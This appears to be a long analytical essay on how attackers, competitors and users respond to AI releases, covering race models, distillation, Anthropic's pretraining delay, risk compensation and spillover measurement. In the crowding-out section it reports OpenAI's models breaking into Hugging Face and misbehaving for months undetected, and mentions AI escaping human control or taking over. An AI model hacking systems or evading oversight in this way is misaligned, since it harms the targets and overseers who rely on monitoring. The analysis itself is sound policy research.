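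Saxe also expects serious attackers to avoid closed models, where the developer's staff can watch and block them, and to use open-weight models that they can modify in private. If so, a developer can release a closed model to everyone and still give defenders an advantage. In the terms of *The Oracle's Gambit*, the attacker would remain on an older model even after a public release, so the developer would gain little by making the public wait. Saxe therefore recommends wide access to closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

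This argument depends on effective monitoring, on open-weight models staying behind, and on defenders acting on what they find. The dashboard supports Saxe's view of how readily AI finds flaws, but it counts against the expectation that adoption will be quick enough, at least among volunteers. An advantage may also greatly help mediocre attackers, who couldn't get into most organizations before, even if it adds little for skilled ones.

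Saxe would go further and have American companies release stronger open-weight models. Saxe concedes that this would help attackers, but argues that otherwise much of the world's software might come to run on models under the Chinese government's indirect control. This argument concerns dependence on a foreign supplier, and a reader can accept the case for wide, monitored access without accepting it.

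Vetting creates a different problem, because the people who pass it tend to work for large organizations. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) points out that companies with expensive contracts depend on open-source projects with no security budget. Independent maintainers receive reports of flaws without getting the tool that large companies use to find them. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism, arguing in *Daybreak* that defensive AI "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few" and that reports "do not protect anyone" on their own. In its *Patch the Planet* program, through which Calif audited PHP, engineers check findings before maintainers see them and help write the patches.

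PHP's experience suggests that such help works but doesn't remove the shortage of people. The project had the audit, the best models and money for staff, and still needed ten weeks. Team member Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a small group of volunteers and contractors handles PHP's security reports, and that one of them has to read each report before the team reaches a verdict. Between July and October, the team dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. A deadline can make a reluctant company work faster, but with an overloaded maintainer it passes without a patch, which is the outcome in the bottom row of the disclosure table. Paying for more maintainers would help these projects more than extending the window.

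Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described the wider version of this idea in a 2025 essay against treating AI misuse as a problem of nonproliferation. She argued that a new capability usually appears first in a few expensive models and becomes cheap and common later. Society can use the time in between, which she called an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for a capability that nobody will be able to contain for good. Unlike the window in *The Oracle's Gambit*, this buffer exists even if no developer chooses to create one, because competitors need time to catch up. A developer can shorten it by publishing a model's parameters.

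*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) describes three kinds of measures that the preparation might include: those that help people avoid a harmful use of AI, those that defend against it when it happens, and those that repair the damage afterward. For a bank facing AI-assisted fraud, these might be a law against the fraud, a better filter and a fund for refunds. Repair measures still help when a head start fails, since a customer can get a refund even if the filter wasn't ready in time.

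## How competitors respond to a release or a delay

A release can shorten the time society has to prepare for a new capability, because that time depends on how soon competitors match it. The release may push competitors to launch earlier, give them material to learn from, or convince them that something they had doubted is possible. A delay may have the opposite effect, or it may let someone else release the capability first.

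### Pressure, expectations and imitation

A company that launches a better model can take customers, investors and recruits from its competitors. Those competitors can limit their losses by launching their own models sooner, perhaps with less testing. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories have firsthand experience of this pressure, but their statement does not measure how much it sped up any model's release.

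It is hard to measure how much a release speeds up a rival, because an assessor needs to know when the rival would otherwise have launched. Google announced its chatbot Bard about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but Google had worked on language models for years and might have launched one anyway. Suppose a release leads a rival to launch three months early, and the rival's model adds 5 frauds a month. The release then causes 15 frauds through the rival's model, on top of any through its own. Now suppose the rival also skips some safety work to launch early, so its model adds 8 frauds a month instead of 5, and the model stays in use for a year after the original launch date. The release then causes 24 frauds in the three early months and 3 extra frauds a month over the following year, for a total of 60. The skipped safety work accounts for 45 of them.

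Competitors can learn from a rival's success even if they can't copy it. Suppose a new training method costs $100 million to try and would earn $300 million if it worked. A company that gives it a 25% chance of working expects to earn $75 million, so it doesn't try. Once a rival shows that such a method works, the company may raise its estimate to 90%, which brings the expected earnings to $270 million, and start at once. An announcement can be enough to prompt this response, so restricting access to a model doesn't prevent it. Lambert judges that GLM-5.3 caught up with the restricted Mythos Preview within months. We don't know how much Anthropic's announcement contributed, because GLM-5.3's developer may already have been on course.

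Competitors cannot imitate a new model from its announcement alone, but they can copy a product's features, apply published methods, or train their own models on the new model's answers.

### How much distillation matters

In distillation, a developer has a strong "teacher" model answer questions or demonstrate tasks, then trains a "student" model, usually smaller, on the results. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, found that the practice had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a model made by Alibaba. Distillation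 is attractive because a team can pay for a difficult answer once and reuse it. It is legal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. After US agencies publicized their accusations in September, China's Commerce Ministry called them groundless and described distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026,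 *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state newspaper Global Times).

The ministry's reply mostly addresses whether distillation is legitimate. Distillation could be a common technique and still explain most of the narrowing. But the documents Reuters reviewed don't establish the American claim either, because they show that Chinese developers use output from American models but not how good the Chinese models would be without it. Distillation also can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Comparing how far Chinese models lag before and after American companies cut off suspected distillers would provide better evidence.

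Even a modest contribution from distillation matters for a release decision, because competitors can collect a publicly released model's answers whether or not the developer publishes its parameters. In the earlier example of displacement, safeguards prevent about 46% of the harm over two years if a good substitute arrives after nine months, but only 37% if distillation brings the substitute forward to six months.

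### Models of the race

Much of the theory goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster leaves every team with 0.

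Suppose there are two teams, both capabilities are public, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the follower can expect s(1 − e). To win instead, the follower has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then its expected payoff. Cutting doesn't pay as long as s is at most Δ/e, so that is as much safety as the leader can afford, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.5, the results are:

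| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In this model, a release that cuts the follower's lag from 0.4 to 0.1 quadruples the danger, even if the released AI is harmless.

Information about capabilities also raises the risk. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1 and neither team knows its own or its rival's, both take full precautions at this level of enmity. If both capabilities are public, the chance of disaster averages about 42%, because a team that is slightly behind knows that a small cut in safety would put it ahead. The risk also rises with the number of teams. Five uninformed teams would each choose a safety level of only 0.4, where 1 means full precautions.

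*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or surpass people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". In the model, when more firms split a fixed pool of industry resources, a larger share of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

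Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), a public policy school, that this is because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part. Suppose, as an invented example, that AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 200, and otherwise earns the winner 100. Even a firm certain to win expects 60 − 80 = −20. But if its rival carries on, a firm with an even chance of winning expects 30 − 80 = −50 by racing and −80 by dropping out, so it races.

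The 80 appears on both sides of that comparison and cancels. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses this cancellation to argue that competitors will deploy early however large the catastrophe might be. That conclusion depends on the danger being the same whoever races. A firm would drop out if doing so reduced the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 20%, for example because its rival could be more careful. The firm would then expect −40 outside the race and −50 inside it.

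Other models also show how much the results depend on the assumptions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Evenly matched firms pause if they are only slightly ahead of safety but race if far ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes two further results: a high risk of disaster rules out perpetual racing, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Secrecy, which helps in the 2013 model, is therefore a hindrance in this one because firms need to see that their rivals are holding back.

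Adding firms can raise or lower risk, depending on the model. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies players whose combined activity threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. Having at least two players creates the danger, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. In the 2026 model, which Polborn co-wrote, more firms mean more risk. An assessor who says that a release will "fuel the race" therefore has to specify what the competitors can see, how close they are, and whether their resources are fixed.

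### When safety rules move the work elsewhere

Companies also adjust to rules imposed on other companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer that builds an AI system and a specialist, such as a healthcare company, that adapts it. Each pays to improve safety and performance, and they share the revenue.

Suppose that without regulation the developer brings safety to 3 and the specialist raises it to 5. A regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to reach at least 4. Because the specialist must now reach 4 whatever the developer provides, the developer can save money by stopping at 1. The specialist then raises safety only to 4, so the rule has made the product less safe. An assessor who held the developer's behavior fixed would have expected no effect, because the product already met the requirement.

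The numbers are invented, but Laufer and colleagues proved that in their model there is always a weak rule that backfires this way if costs rise with the square of the investment and the companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. A rule can backfire only if its standard is no higher than the safety level the companies would have reached anyway, and it can't backfire if it applies only to the general developer. Suitable standards for both companies can leave both better off, because each can invest in safety without worrying that the other will do less. The model leaves out accidents and lawsuits and represents safety as a single number, so it is more useful for identifying a possible mistake than for predicting how a particular law would work.

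Stricter safety demands on established companies can also bring in new competitors. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) modeled a market in which an incumbent risks its reputation unless its model is safe enough, while a newcomer faces less scrutiny. Meeting the safety demand lowers the performance of the incumbent's model, so the newcomer can compete with much less training data. If users then move to the newcomer, average safety may rise less than it would have if they had stayed, or even fall.

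### Anthropic's six-week delay

A developer can also slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On November 30 he announced in a second essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior fits human values and intentions.

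If nothing else changed, dangerous capabilities would arrive 42 days later. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the delay and got a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5–7% of that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this slightly underestimates the effect and compares it with the effect of making developers wait before they use each new model for AI research. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry, and Anthropic is trying 14 days.

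| Measure | Modeled median delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; nearly all white-collar work: about 3.5–5 months |

A two-week wait achieves more than a six-week delay because it applies to each new model and slows the process by which AI speeds up AI research. Its effect is still limited, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Gould and Bostock (2026) give this reason in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to explain why a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by only about four months in the same group's model.

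Anthropic continues its other research and its rivals continue theirs, which could account for the 39 or 40 days that disappear. A single median can't show how much each contributes. Suppose the decision sets Anthropic back by d days, and Anthropic would otherwise have reached a dangerous capability L days before its nearest rival. The capability then arrives later by d or L days, whichever is smaller. The invented cases below show how the 42 days could divide.

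| Anthropic's own setback (d) | Lead over nearest rival (L) | Delay in first arrival | Days lost to Anthropic's own research | Days lost to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 3 | 39 | 0 |
| 15 | 10 | 10 | 27 | 5 |
| 42 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 39 |

The top and bottom rows both show a 3-day delay, but Anthropic could lengthen the one in the top row by stopping more of its own work, while only its rivals could lengthen the one in the bottom row.

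The available evidence points mainly to Anthropic's own research. Lifland stresses that the company has not stopped research and development. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough that later stages of training could turn them into an AI that can fully automate research. They add that researchers would keep discovering better methods under a limit on pretraining. A company could apply them all as soon as the limit ended, and its rivals could speed up if the methods leaked. This evidence is not enough to estimate a percentage for either cause.

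The six-week pause in pretraining may matter more to Anthropic than to the world. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Losing the full six weeks would cut a three-month lead nearly in half.

How much Anthropic sacrifices by delaying depends on what it would have done otherwise. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks refining them anyway. If so, the delay would change little. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a pretense.

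Days of delay also don't measure the whole benefit. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to projects such as alignment. Their work could make the next model safer even if it arrived on the original date. Better security could also stop a competitor from stealing the model's parameters, which would give the competitor the full model rather than just the answers used in distillation.

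### Whether others follow

The figure of 2 to 3 days also leaves out that Anthropic's example might persuade others to slow down. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, since they no longer need to sacrifice as much safety to keep up. Amodei has long argued for such a "race to the top". According to the November essay, he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

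Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic also pushes others to race by building more capable models. The mechanism and the push to race could both be real, but the recruiting story is evidence only for the mechanism.

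Some evidence suggests that rivals respond, at least in words. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's September call within a day, while the governments in Washington and Beijing did not take it up. Larsen and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits on how capable pretrained models may become until developers can better understand and monitor them. But rivals have had only days to respond to the delay itself, and endorsing a call is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up six weeks of training.

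Parekh recounts that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. This shows that the government can intervene quickly, but not that a company's voluntary delay would lead it to do so. Lifland thinks a full pause in AI research and development would better signal seriousness to China, followed by negotiations on an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

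Even a small chance that a delay persuades other developers to slow down could matter more than its direct effect. Suppose the delay by itself gains 2.5 days and has a 1% chance of causing a coordinated slowdown of one year. The possible slowdown then adds 3.65 days to the expected gain, more than the delay itself. If the chance is 0.1%, it adds only about 0.37 days. Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell whether the chance is 1% or 0.1%. The delay could also lead a rival to speed up if it sees a chance to take the lead.

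Competitors are more likely to slow down if they can check that Anthropic has. In September, Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Evaluators with that access could also report whether Anthropic delayed the training run until January.

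## When safer systems lead people to take more risk

Anthropic plans to use its six-week delay to improve security and alignment. If the work succeeds, each use of the next model should carry less risk. But Anthropic may then release the model more widely, and customers may trust it with more important tasks. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because a safety measure has made an activity seem safer. This can cancel some or all of the measure's benefit, or even leave total risk higher than it would have been without the measure.

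### Seat belts

The idea became famous through a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman. In the 1960s, US regulators had required carmakers to install seat belts, padded instrument panels and other safety features. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman found that the rules had not reduced deaths. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn’t* recounts that fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died. Peltzman tentatively suggested that drivers who felt protected drove more "intensely".

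The engineering figure is a partial estimate, because it assumes driving habits don't change. Driving would have had to become 20% more dangerous to cancel the benefit completely. Later researchers mostly found a much smaller response. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it.

Seat belt laws allowed a better test, because US states adopted them at different times. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), used data from 1983 to 1997 on how many people in each state wore belts. In a simple comparison, states with more belt use had more deaths per mile, both inside and outside cars, but this may be because people buckle up more where the roads are dangerous. To measure the effect of the belts themselves, Cohen and Einav isolated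 the changes in belt use that the laws had caused.

They then found that each additional percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year. Deaths did not change significantly among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a driver's belt can affect only through the driver's behavior. Raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500–3,000 lives a year, well below the government's estimate of 5,536. The gap may be due to careless driving, or to cautious people being more likely to obey a belt law and having less to gain from it. The 1,500–3,000 estimate already accounts for any additional deaths among belted drivers who took more risks on empty roads.

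Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and added data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5–9%. Most of their estimates show no effect on deaths outside cars. But when they gave more weight to populous states, three of four estimates showed more deaths outside cars after a state moved from a weaker law to a stronger one. Drivers may therefore respond to the laws by taking slightly more risk, but not nearly enough to cancel out the lives saved.

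Peltzman, an emeritus professor at Chicago Booth, called the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" in an interview published by the school, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He said an undergraduate who handed it in today would have to redo it. He still expects every regulation to cause some offsetting behavior, and notes that critics dispute its size rather than its existence.

How much more risk people take seems to depend on what they gain from it. In NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, a mandatory head and neck restraint almost eliminated serious driver injuries, but accidents per race rose. A little more speed can win a race, while it saves a commuter only a minute or two.

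### A developer's choice

*Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this reasoning to an AI developer. The developer chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. A higher C brings more benefit but also more danger. Safety work, S, reduces the danger at any given C. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), and the developer maximizes

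(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

Here k is how much better the developer considers life without AI than a catastrophe, in the same units as C. A small increase in C raises the first factor by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the second by a proportion 1/S. The developer stops where the two are equal, at C = S − k. (If S is less than k, it deploys nothing.) The chance of catastrophe is then

1 − e^(−(1 − k/S))

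If k is zero, S cancels out, and safety work makes no difference to the risk. If k is positive, more safety work raises the risk. Safety work lowers the risk only if k is negative, which would mean the developer considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe.

That result assumes that C can rise without limit. In practice, beyond some point, more capability or wider deployment would cost more than it brought in, even if it were perfectly safe. A developer that has reached this cap has no reason to deploy more when safety improves. The table shows what happens when safety work doubles from S = 10 to S = 20.

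| Developer's situation | C before | C after | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 5, C capped at 5 | 5 | 5 | 39% | 22% |
| k = 5, C capped at 8 | 5 | 8 | 39% | 33% |
| k = 0, no cap | 10 | 20 | 63% | 63% |
| k = 5, no cap | 5 | 15 | 39% | 53% |

In a partial assessment of the last case, we would hold C at 5 and predict that the risk would fall to 22%, but it actually rises to 53%. The developer's choice makes sense by its own standards, because its expected payoff rises from 6.1 to 9.4. But everyone else also bears the additional risk, and they may get much less of the benefit.

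Trammell compares safety work to a price cut. The developer can now get more capability for the same risk, and may respond by increasing capability even further, which raises the total risk. This effect is strongest when fear keeps people's activity far below its maximum. Trammell suggests that heroin kills fewer people than alcohol because the danger keeps most people away from it. If heroin were exactly as safe as alcohol, it might attract enough users to kill more people. In aviation, better safety first made flying common enough for there to be many crashes, then made each flight far safer once there was little to gain from flying more recklessly.

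One commenter on the post thought that fear was not holding AI developers back. The commenter said it might in the future, but found it also plausible that developers would always go "full steam ahead", in which case safety work would simply reduce risk. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint in 2024 but expected more as AI became more dangerous. Developers have since shown more restraint. Anthropic, for example, has limited access to its Mythos models. When a company holds a model back because of its dangers, better safeguards can lead directly to wider release.

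Mistaken beliefs can make compensation worse. Suppose k is zero and an advance doubles S from 10 to 20, but the developer believes it has tripled S to 30. The developer then raises C to 30, and the risk rises from 63% to 78%. Competition often adds to the effect, according to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, although compensation can occur without it.

When researchers measure safety improvements, they usually find some benefit, as with seat belts. Developers also take time to respond, and until they do, the risk is lower. Trammell doesn't conclude that safety work usually backfires. Other things being equal, Trammell advises concentrating on systems that developers will deploy anyway, because making those safer does less to encourage the deployment of something more dangerous.

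### Users who check less

People who use AI can also compensate. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong, and a user checks half of its answers and catches every error in that half. Of 100 answers, 5 errors get through. Now suppose a new model halves the error rate. If the user keeps checking half the answers, 2.5 errors get through, but if the user stops checking, 5 get through, as before. A more careful user, who checked 90% of the old model's answers, let only 1 error through. If that user stops checking, 5 get through despite the better model. As with the developer, compensation can do the most harm where people were being the most careful.

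Users can also respond to a more reliable agent by giving it tasks where mistakes cost more. Suppose an agent that only drafts emails makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and each mistake costs $100. A better agent makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, so its user lets it make payments, where a mistake costs $2,000. The expected loss per 1,000 tasks rises from $100 to $200.

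Recent studies of how people check AI answers provide only indirect evidence of compensation, because they vary something other than how often the AI is right. The closest is *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment with displays that show how uncertain an AI's answer is. Such a display is a safety feature, yet people who saw a version based on "relational" uncertainty clicked on source links less than people who saw no display. Compared with the relational group, people who saw a version that rated the answer as a whole had about twice the odds of reporting more frequent link use. The relational display may have told people enough to judge the answer without opening the sources, so using links less may have been sensible.

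In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), 108 people judged AI answers, 70% of which were correct. Those who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers (a correlation of 0.57). The AI was equally accurate for everyone, so the differences in trust came from the people, and the experiment can't show what they would have done if the AI had improved. Automated help with judging the answers didn't make people significantly less accurate overall, which is mild evidence against compensation.

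People may also find AI's answers harder to check as they give it harder work. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025) asked 22 people whether they could verify solutions to several problems. For simple problems, 86% said yes, but for complex ones, only 59% did. The sample is tiny and the answers are self-assessments, but the result suggests that users who move on to harder tasks may check less without deciding to.

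Acceptance is also a poor measure of checking, because a person may accept an answer after verifying it carefully. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) separates the two in its table of earlier experiments, and several of those experiments recorded only whether people relied on the AI. A direct test would follow the same users as a model's error rate fell, and record what they checked and what they allowed their agents to do.

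Less checking can be a benefit. *Alignment Debt* (2025) treats checking as a burden that unreliable AI places on its users. Econlib's David Henderson made a similar point to Peltzman about driving: getting somewhere faster is a benefit, even if a count of deaths leaves it out. A release could leave the number of errors unchanged and still save people many hours. But the time saved does little for a patient or customer harmed by an error that somebody else didn't check for.

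### Safety work that replaces other safety work

More safety work by one group can also lead another group to do less, which economists call crowding out. In Laufer and colleagues' model, for example, a developer spends less on safety when a rule requires a specialist to make up the difference. A 2026 argument from the effective altruism movement applies this idea to outside researchers and charities that work on AI safety.

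The first part of the argument is that companies have commercial reasons to invest in safety, which protects their brands and helps them avoid lawsuits. A company therefore spends on safety until another dollar would earn more if spent on capabilities. If outsiders provide safety work the company would have paid for, it can put the savings into building more powerful models. This assumes that the company would have bought very similar work at about the same time.

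The second part concerns visible failures. When an AI system does something alarming, companies, governments and the public worry more and demand more safety. This makes failures rarer, so worry fades and effort declines. Preventing a failure may therefore also prevent the worry and demand for safety that it would have caused.

Suppose outsiders add 10 units of safety work, and companies cut their own by 6. Suppose also that the added work prevents an incident after which regulators would have required another 5 units. Total effort is then 1 unit lower than it would have been without the outsiders' work. If the companies cut only 3 units, it is 2 units higher. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so safety work could be harmful overall, but this argument can't show that it is.

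The argument relies heavily on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. In this argument, the incident is a sign that OpenAI's safety work had fallen behind its models' abilities, and evidence that more warnings are likely and that governments may act on them. Another premise is that companies have had stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety since the incident. The final premise is that warnings are useful only while people can still recover from them. Once an AI system can take over, a safety failure may leave no one able to respond. On this view, small public failures now could lead to a treaty before that point, and preventing them could be slightly harmful.

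Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and that Lieu cited the Hugging Face incident as one reason for it. Lieu also cited weak safeguards on two Anthropic models. The bill has only been introduced, which is much easier than passing it.

The most serious objection is that incidents are certain to hurt people but might not lead to the expected reform. An incident large enough to produce a treaty would probably have many victims. By the same reasoning, aviation engineers should have left known faults in aircraft so that crashes would lead to stricter rules.

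Reactions are also hard to predict. Lawmakers might respond to a break-in with rules about hacking and do nothing about AI systems that escape human control. People may get used to incidents, or overreact to one and pass a bad law. Proponents of the argument accept that governments may do too little or too much. A commenter on *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* also cites METR as saying that the Hugging Face incident might be the last useful warning. If that is right, waiting for another would give up safety now without any benefit.

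Much safety work doesn't hide failures. The argument doesn't apply to research on how to verify a treaty, or to ambitious alignment research that would matter only for future systems. Other work makes failures easier to see. One of Trammell's commenters pointed out that a lot of technical safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that an unusually optimistic developer will press ahead alone. Monitoring also makes failures easier to see. OpenAI's models misbehaved over a period of months, and the company didn't learn of some of the hacks for weeks. Closer monitoring could have warned the public earlier and limited the break-in at Hugging Face.

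## How economists measure spillovers, and what carries over to AI

Most responses to AI releases, such as crowding out and racing, are still unmeasured. Economists have measured similar responses in schools and job markets, where helping some people changed the outcomes of others. They call these changes spillovers, meaning effects on people who did not receive the treatment or use the product. Some of their methods would work for AI, and one team has already applied them to an AI writing tool.

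### When the treatment reaches the control group

In an ordinary experiment, researchers give a treatment to randomly chosen people and compare them with the rest. The comparison is reliable only if treating one person does not affect anyone else. Statisticians call this the assumption of no interference.

Suppose 100 people compete for 50 jobs, and half of them get a job coach. Of the 50 with a coach, 30 find work, compared with 20 of the 50 without one. An experimenter would report that coaching raises the chance of finding work from 40% to 60%. But the coaches created no jobs, so if all 100 people had one, 50 would find work, the same number as if nobody did.

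Coaching can therefore help one person a great deal and still achieve nothing when everyone gets it. To see how both can be true, write Y(d, m) for a person's chance of finding work. Here d is 1 if the person has a coach and 0 if not, and m is the state of the market: m0 if nobody else has a coach and m1 if everybody else does. The effect of coaching everyone is

Y(1, m1) − Y(0, m0) = [Y(1, m1) − Y(0, m1)] + [Y(0, m1) − Y(0, m0)]

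The bracket with m1 in both terms is the effect of a coach on one person whose rivals all have coaches. The other bracket is the effect on a person without a coach when everyone else gets one. If that person's chance drops from 50% to about 33%, the brackets are +17 and −17 percentage points, and they cancel. An ordinary experiment compares people in the same market, so it can't measure how the market has changed. In an AI release, m is the behavior of attackers, defenders, competitors and users.

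A related problem is the Lucas critique. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern observed under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behavior when the policy changes. To predict the effect of a new policy, forecasters therefore need to know how people make decisions as well as what they have done so far.

### Randomizing whole markets

Researchers can measure interference by varying the share of people in each market who receive the treatment. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, did this with a French program that paid private agencies to help young graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. In each of 235 local job markets, the researchers randomly set the share of eligible graduates to be offered help at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then randomly chose which graduates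 would get an offer.

In markets where the agencies worked, graduates with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job after eight months than graduates without one. But graduates without an offer in those markets were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than graduates in markets where nobody got an offer. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from graduates without an offer doing worse. Graduates with an offer were only about 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job than those in the untouched markets, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

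Only about a third of the people with an offer enrolled. According to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*, the gains of those who enrolled were offset by losses among those who had an offer but didn't take it up. After twelve months, even the advantage within the same market had disappeared. The losses were largest where jobs were scarcest. In the most competitive markets, graduates without an offer were 7.7 points behind those in markets where no one had one.

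The method measures the direct effect and the spillover without a theory of how job markets work. But it needs many separate markets, and even 235 were barely enough. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, and Crépon and colleagues could not tell whether it grew with the share of people who got an offer. They had no data on less educated job seekers, who may also have lost jobs to the graduates.

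### Distance and networks

When markets or communities overlap, researchers can measure how much treatment occurs near each person. The Bogotá policing study did this by tracking crime on streets close to the patrols. *Worms* (Miguel and Kremer, 2004), a well-known earlier example, studied a program that gave Kenyan schoolchildren drugs against intestinal worms.

Worms spread from child to child, so treating some children can protect others. An experiment that randomizes treatment among children within a school underestimates the benefit because it misses the gain to untreated children and compares treated children with classmates who are healthier than they would have been if no one had been treated.

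Miguel and Kremer instead studied 75 schools divided into three groups of 25. One group began treatment in 1998, another in 1999 and the last in 2001, so the schools still waiting served as a control group. By early 1999, 27% of pupils in the schools treated first had moderate or heavy infections, compared with 52% in schools about to start. The program cut absence from school by about a quarter, though test scores did not improve.

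To measure spillovers between schools, Miguel and Kremer counted the treated pupils within 3 kilometers of each school and between 3 and 6 kilometers away, while accounting for the total number of pupils in the same area. Suppose two schools each have 2,000 other pupils nearby, but by chance 1,500 of those near the first school attend treated schools, compared with 500 near the second. If worms are rarer at the first school, the treatment of its neighbors probably helped.

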